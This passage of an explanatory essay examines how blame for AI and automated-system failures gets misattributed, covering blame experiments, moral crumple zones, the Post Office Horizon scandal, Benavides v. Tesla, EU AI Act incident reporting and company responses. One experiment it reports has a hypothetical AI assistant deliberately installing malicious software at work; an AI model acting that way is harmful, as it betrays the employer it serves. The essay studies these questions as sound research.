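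The records do seem to raise awareness. Richards and colleagues cite a study of an undergraduate machine-learning course that used the database, after which students understood AI harms better and felt more urgency about them. This is useful, but students do not learn from it how to find a fault.

### From one failed algorithm to the next

A wrong attribution can also change what the public believes about systems that had no part in the incident. Longoni and colleagues tested this in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had fallen from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. On a scale from 1 to 7, they then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

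The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The effect size, *d*, was 0.36, which means the gap was 0.36 times the standard deviation (the typical spread of the answers). If the answers were roughly bell-shaped, someone who read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than someone who read about the person about 60 per cent of the time. The effect was almost the same in a nationally representative sample (0.35) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34). Reported effects ranged from 0.32 to 0.65 across the main studies.

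The researchers think people see algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are. When participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45). It also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. People may be wrong to find that person's role reassuring, because people often accept a machine's wrong advice.

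Every participant in these studies read about a failure, so the results cannot show how much the news changed anyone's mind. People may already have expected more errors from algorithms. Some of the studies reduced this problem by telling everyone that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations were inaccurate. Generalising is also sometimes reasonable. If Arkansas and Kentucky had bought the same program, a failure in one state would be a good reason to worry about the other.

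Later experiments partly support the finding.

- *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people again generalised AI errors more than comparable human errors. It offers a different explanation, that people think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.
- Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested moral judgments instead of expected errors. In their first study, with 720 participants, an assistant deliberately installed malicious software at work. This damaged opinions of chatbot assistants and of human assistants to a similar degree.
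- In their second study, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, and people judged AIs or humans in general. The immoral act raised the rating of how likely AIs were to act immorally from 2.51 to 3.61 out of 7. The rating for humans hardly moved, from 4.05 to 4.15. Even after the misconduct, people thought less badly of AIs than of humans.

The kind of mistake may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reports that people infer too much from AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. But in a preregistered experiment with 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues found that errors on easy tasks did not reduce use of the AI significantly more than errors on hard ones (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*).

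### Wrongly blaming the AI, and wrongly blaming a person

If people wrongly blame the AI, they may replace it and keep the process that failed. If the Pentagon had responded to Minab by buying a rival to Maven, the new program would have received the same record listing the school as a military site. In experiments by Longoni and colleagues, people who read about an algorithm's failure said they were less likely to apply for benefits they needed if an algorithm would do the calculation, with effects of 0.27 and 0.55 in two studies. These were stated intentions, but a story that wrongly blames AI could also plausibly deter someone from claiming money from an office whose software works.

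Wrongly blaming a person leaves a bad system in use. Waymo could retrain the agent who answered "No" in Austin, but the next agent might face the same two-part question, and the car might still act on a single answer. The case of the home electrocardiogram device is clearer. Its maker attributed five missed heart attacks to use errors. Although one such event might be an individual's mistake, five similar ones suggest that the device makes that mistake likely. Only someone who reads the reports together will notice the pattern, and the label "use error" gives an engineer little reason to do so.

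The label also affects how many people treat an incident as a warning. If readers generalise less from a person's failure than from an algorithm's, fewer of the other organisations that use similar software will be alerted when a company calls an AI fault human error. This is probably the more dangerous mistake when thousands of customers use the same product, because they all still have the fault.

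An organisation that can't tell which explanation is right can choose a repair that would help in either case, as Amazon did when it required a second person to review changes. But the original fault may still be there, and the next team to use the tool may not have a reviewer.

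## What a wrong attribution does to accountability

A court deciding who pays for an injury usually has to name somebody. If it names the wrong party, it can ruin a person who did little wrong or leave the injured person with nobody to claim from.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that responsibility for an accident involving an automated system "may be misattributed to a human actor who had limited control". She compares the system's human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs some of the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, and people go on thinking the system is sound. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

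Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the human-error explanation left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

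Her second example, Air France Flight 447, is less convincing. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they raised the nose until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. But Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. She makes a better point about certification, which is that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so almost anything that goes wrong after the handover is the pilot's failure by definition.

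Elish also describes a case where the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly, and newspapers blamed the computer. The story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not see that anything was wrong. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame in the first days after a highly publicised accident, and when they appear to have had a chance to act. In the Spring, Texas, crash, officials believed that nobody was at the wheel and able to act, so the car was blamed.

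*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests that one practical reason for the pattern is that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. Its example is the sentence given to Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe. Her case fits only in part because, although people are bad at monitoring automated cars, she was also streaming a television show.

### How people share blame between a driver and a car

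Elish picked her cases to illustrate an idea, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is. Awad et al. (2020) tested a similar pattern in five studies. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. In the main versions, a person and a machine shared control: one drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Participants rated each driver's blame or causal responsibility on a 100-point scale.

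When only one of the two drivers had erred, that driver got far more blame, whether human or machine. Blame differed between human and machine when both had erred, the first driver by heading for the pedestrian and the second by failing to intervene.

| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra blame on the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description of the crash | 16.9 |
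| 2 | 382 | A similar description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A dilemma between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The first study included a control in which machines filled both roles in the car. The machine acting as main driver got 68 points when its backup was another machine, but 57.2 when its backup was a person. It had done exactly the same thing in both versions, so the presence of a human who could have intervened seems to have reduced the blame it received.

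Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers in such cases, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. Their last study only weakly supports this prediction. In the representative sample, the machine's rating was about 66 and the human's was 2.6 points higher, so people blamed both heavily and almost equally.

Other research is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones in all the situations they tested. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of firefighters' views, cites work in which people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because they thought the humans had less control, but still held them partly responsible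 at high levels of automation.

These experiments do not show a general prejudice against human operators. But the participants in Awad and Levine's studies knew exactly who had done what, while someone reading about Three Mile Island in April 1979 knew what the operators had done and very little about the control room. Elish's pattern may result more from which facts emerge first than from how people weigh them.

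### Blaming the algorithm

Wrongly blaming an AI system lets an organisation present its own choice as something a computer did. Elish mentions that in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "blaming the computer" as a barrier to accountability.

Stanford's hospital system did this in December 2020, when it allocated its first 5,000 doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. Only seven went to its more than 1,300 resident physicians, many of whom were treating Covid patients. When residents protested, an administrator told them that the algorithm had not worked properly. The algorithm was a short formula that involved no machine learning. It gave points for factors such as age and place of work, which put residents at a disadvantage because they tend to be young and to rotate between departments. Stanford's own staff had chosen the factors and their weights, and had not checked the resulting list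 against common sense. Crootof objects to blaming AI for the strike on Minab on similar grounds.

Blame placed on a machine may also end up with the wrong person, because a machine cannot pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of accidental harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used an AI-cloned voice. Each participant judged two cases, first dividing fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

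Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user, rather than to the company that deployed it, in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI. The range is wide because the researchers measured this "leakage" in several ways.

Suppose a juror gives the company 60 per cent of the fault, the user 10 and the AI 30, and the victim has lost $100,000. If the AI's 30 points all go to the company, the victim can recover the full amount. If 10 of those points go to the victim, she loses $10,000 under the usual American rule, which reduces damages by the victim's share of fault. Under an older rule, contributory negligence, any fault on her part defeats the claim and she gets nothing. The evidence comes from a small online experiment with made-up cases, but it suggests that blaming the AI can cost the injured person money, even when nobody set out to blame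 that person.

### The Post Office and its Horizon software

The British Post Office scandal involved accounting software rather than AI, but it is a clear example of what happens when an institution trusts a system's records over the people who use the system.

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed money missing when none was. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference, and treated many as thieves. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures, for offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions, even though it was the supposed victim and controlled much of the evidence.

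Some of those convicted went to prison, and others lost their homes or businesses. The Post Office had told many of them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. As with the use errors reported for the home electrocardiogram device, only someone who looked at the cases together could see the pattern. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in May 2024.

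A change in the rules of evidence made the prosecutions easier. A 1984 law required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster who suspected a bug therefore had to find evidence of it in a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine.

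Changing the presumption is hard because it also covers breathalysers and other routine devices. If prosecutors had to prove that every such device was reliable, many simple cases would become slow and expensive. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reform from January to April 2025, but this did not itself change the rule.

The presumption would be an even worse fit for AI. An accounting program gives the right total when it works properly, but a triage model can work properly and still be wrong about one patient in ten. Showing that the model was working properly would therefore do little to establish whether it was right on a particular night.

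### Benavides v. Tesla: a verdict in percentages

A criminal court must decide whether the defendant is guilty, while a civil court can often divide responsibility, as a federal jury in Miami did in August 2025.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

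The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims, but the jury could still assign him a share of the responsibility. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share came to roughly $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, to punish and deter. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

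Juries do not explain their percentages, but the arguments at trial show what this one had to weigh.

| What might have been different | The case that it mattered | Tesla's position |
|---|---|---|
| McGee watches the road | He admitted that he would not have crashed | He was the sole cause |
| Autopilot refuses to run on that road | Tesla's own instructions said to use it only on divided highways without cross traffic | No comparable car in 2019 had all the features the experts wanted |
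| Autopilot shuts out an inattentive driver for longer | It had locked McGee out 23 times in three months, once on that very drive, but he could reset it by parking | Nobody can know that this would have changed his behaviour |

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* details the lockouts and describes the judge's decision to let the case go to a jury. One of the victims' experts had said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, but the judge thought a jury could reasonably accept it.

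Tesla (2025) relied on a replacement comparison when it asked the judge to overturn the verdict. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and the company argued that "No other car in existence would have stopped". It said tests of the most advanced cars of 2019 supported this. If so, Tesla's brakes were no worse than its competitors'. But this doesn't address the point about lockouts, which compares the car with the same car under stricter rules. One of Florida's two tests for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. This test is more exact than the plain but-for test because the victims' lawyers have to specify the alternative.

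The verdict partly contradicts Awad and Levine's prediction, because the jury put most of the responsibility on the human but was hardly lenient with the manufacturer. It may have helped the victims that neither of them was the driver. In most fatal Autopilot crashes the driver was the person killed, and Marquette University Law School points out that a driver found 67 per cent responsible would recover nothing in most states. In the first such case to reach trial, where the driver had been drinking, the jury cleared Tesla.

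In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several allies filed briefs on 9 July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the losses, about $128 million. They argue that excessive awards deter useful inventions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, also filed a brief for Tesla and listed the appeal as pending in August.

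Washington Legal Foundation, another supporter of Tesla's appeal, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there is no basis for punishing the company because the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". This treats the driver as the only culprit, although the jury divided the fault by percentage. The driver's larger share does not determine how badly Tesla behaved. Tesla's design decisions affected every car it sold with the system, whereas McGee's mistake was one driver's on one evening. Whether those decisions were bad enough to justify punishment under Florida law is a fair question. Tesla says they fell far short of the required standard, which it describes as a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter.

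Dividing responsibility still depends on evidence, and companies hold much of it. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist.

### European rules on serious incidents

The EU's AI Act is meant to get such evidence to the authorities before anyone has agreed on the cause. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

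The word "indirectly" means that a human decision between the AI system's error and the harm does not remove the duty to report. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an AI system's misreading of a medical image. On that reasoning, the nurse's acceptance of a wrong ranking would not excuse the triage tool's developer from reporting. The developer's duty begins once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

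These duties start at different times. Under the Act, the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, were due to start in August 2026 or later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office, a separate duty that does not depend on the proposal.

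A voluntary code of practice explains how those developers can comply. Ezell and colleagues criticised its third draft because it called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis" without explaining how to do one or what information to use. The final version, published in July 2025, is more specific. The analysis should describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This allows for several causes, despite the term "root cause", but the code includes no method for ranking them. The developer also analyses its own model, much as device manufacturers analyse their own devices for the FDA.

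A report under the Act does not determine who pays. The Commission proposed separate rules to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, but abandoned them in 2025.

### Who answers after an AI harm

Companies rarely respond publicly to AI incidents when no law requires them to. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports that editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged as responses to an incident. Only five met the database's definition of a response, which is a public acknowledgement from the organisation that built or deployed the system. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. In all five cases, the company could hardly have denied what had happened. The statements promised improvement but did not say what the company had learned or would do differently.

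Other tagged reports quoted companies replying to journalists or regulators, often by blaming somebody else. After a sepsis prediction program made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said customers had been able to tailor it to their own practice. When critics accused Sports Illustrated of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

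Many of the remaining reports described what victims, parents or politicians had done. This helps explain why, surprisingly, knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely.

| Who built and deployed the system | Share of all 962 incidents | Share of the 48 incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody could identify either | 9.4% | 29% |

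Most incidents in the second row involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated in 2023, for example, parents organised meetings and demanded action from the school, the police investigated, and people called for new laws. They turned to public institutions because they had no company to complain to. The percentages are based on only 48 incidents, taken from news stories that people happened to submit to the database, so they may not be representative of AI incidents in general.

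Whether the victim is an organisation or an individual may also matter. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations get fuller responses. Microsoft responded to Tay with a blog post, but when one of its systems harmed another organisation, it opened a formal investigation within a month.

Existing law made more difference than publicity in several cases. In seven incidents that drew a response, users had suffered harm from a system run by the company that built it. Authorities held the company to account in three of the seven, partly by using ordinary trading and data laws. In Detroit, the police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.
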